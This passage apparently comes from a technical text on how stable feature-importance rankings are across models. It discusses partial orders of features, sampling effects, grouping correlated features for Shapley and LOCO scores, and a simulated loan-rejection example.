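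Unlike plotting the scores of repeated runs, this gives equal weight to every good model of a chosen type for a given sample, including those that training would rarely find. It therefore requires a model type, such as small decision trees, for which a computer can list the good models or sample them well. For neural networks, the scores from ordinary runs are a practical substitute, although they describe only the models that training tends to produce.

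In the Lasso example, the distributions for A and B would each have one peak at 0 and another at 10. Two unrelated features that each matter in half of the runs would have the same peaks. A scatter plot of A's scores against B's would distinguish the two cases, because it would show whether B scores 0 whenever A scores 10.

*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021), by Laberge and colleagues, places one feature above another only if all the good models agree, and leaves the other pairs unordered. The resulting partial order is incomplete, but it contradicts none of those models. It also avoids a problem with ties. If features within 1.5 points of each other count as tied, scores of 10, 9 and 8 tie the first with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third. An ordinary ranking with ties cannot represent this, but a partial order can leave two features unordered without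 treating them as equal.

Using a limited number of runs in place of all good models makes agreement look more common than it is. If 5% of runs reverse a pair, all 20 runs in a sample will still agree 36% of the time. Adding runs can only remove comparisons from the partial order. Requiring 95% agreement instead of unanimity is less sensitive to a single odd run, but the comparisons may then not form a consistent order. If A ranks above B in 95% of runs and B ranks above C in 95%, A may rank above C in only 90%, which is below the threshold.

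A partial order can also leave out too much. In the Lasso example, A and B each rank above C in some runs and below it in others, so the partial order contains no comparisons. It therefore omits the fact that A and B together received 10 points in every model, while C received only 6.

Grouping the features preserves this information. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting a correlated group's total score and stating that the order within the group is unreliable. The total is often steadier than the separate scores, because the scores of nearly identical features tend to move in opposite directions. In the earlier example of two scores with a correlation of −0.8, the standard deviation is 0.09 for the difference but only 0.03 for the sum.

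How to calculate the group's total depends on the attribution method. With signed Shapley values, the researcher should add the values within the group for each case before taking absolute values. If A contributes +3 and B contributes −1, their joint contribution is 2, whereas adding the absolute values gives 4. With LOCO, the researcher should refit the model without the whole group, so that no near-copy of a removed feature remains to replace it.

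Grouping correlated features can also make explanations of individual decisions more consistent. Caraker and colleagues simulated 6,602 rejected loan applicants using data with five correlated kinds of income. For 43% of them, the main reason for rejection depended on which of 25 models was used. The most common change was between salary and bonus. Reporting income as one reason would remove these changes, but not those between income and an unrelated feature.

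A group is most useful when its members carry similar information and the runs do not establish their order, so correlation should not be the only basis for forming one. Caraker and colleagues suggest grouping features with correlations above 0.5, but this would combine age and credit history in the Lending Club data, even though their order is clear. It can also put two almost unrelated features in the same group because each is correlated with a third.
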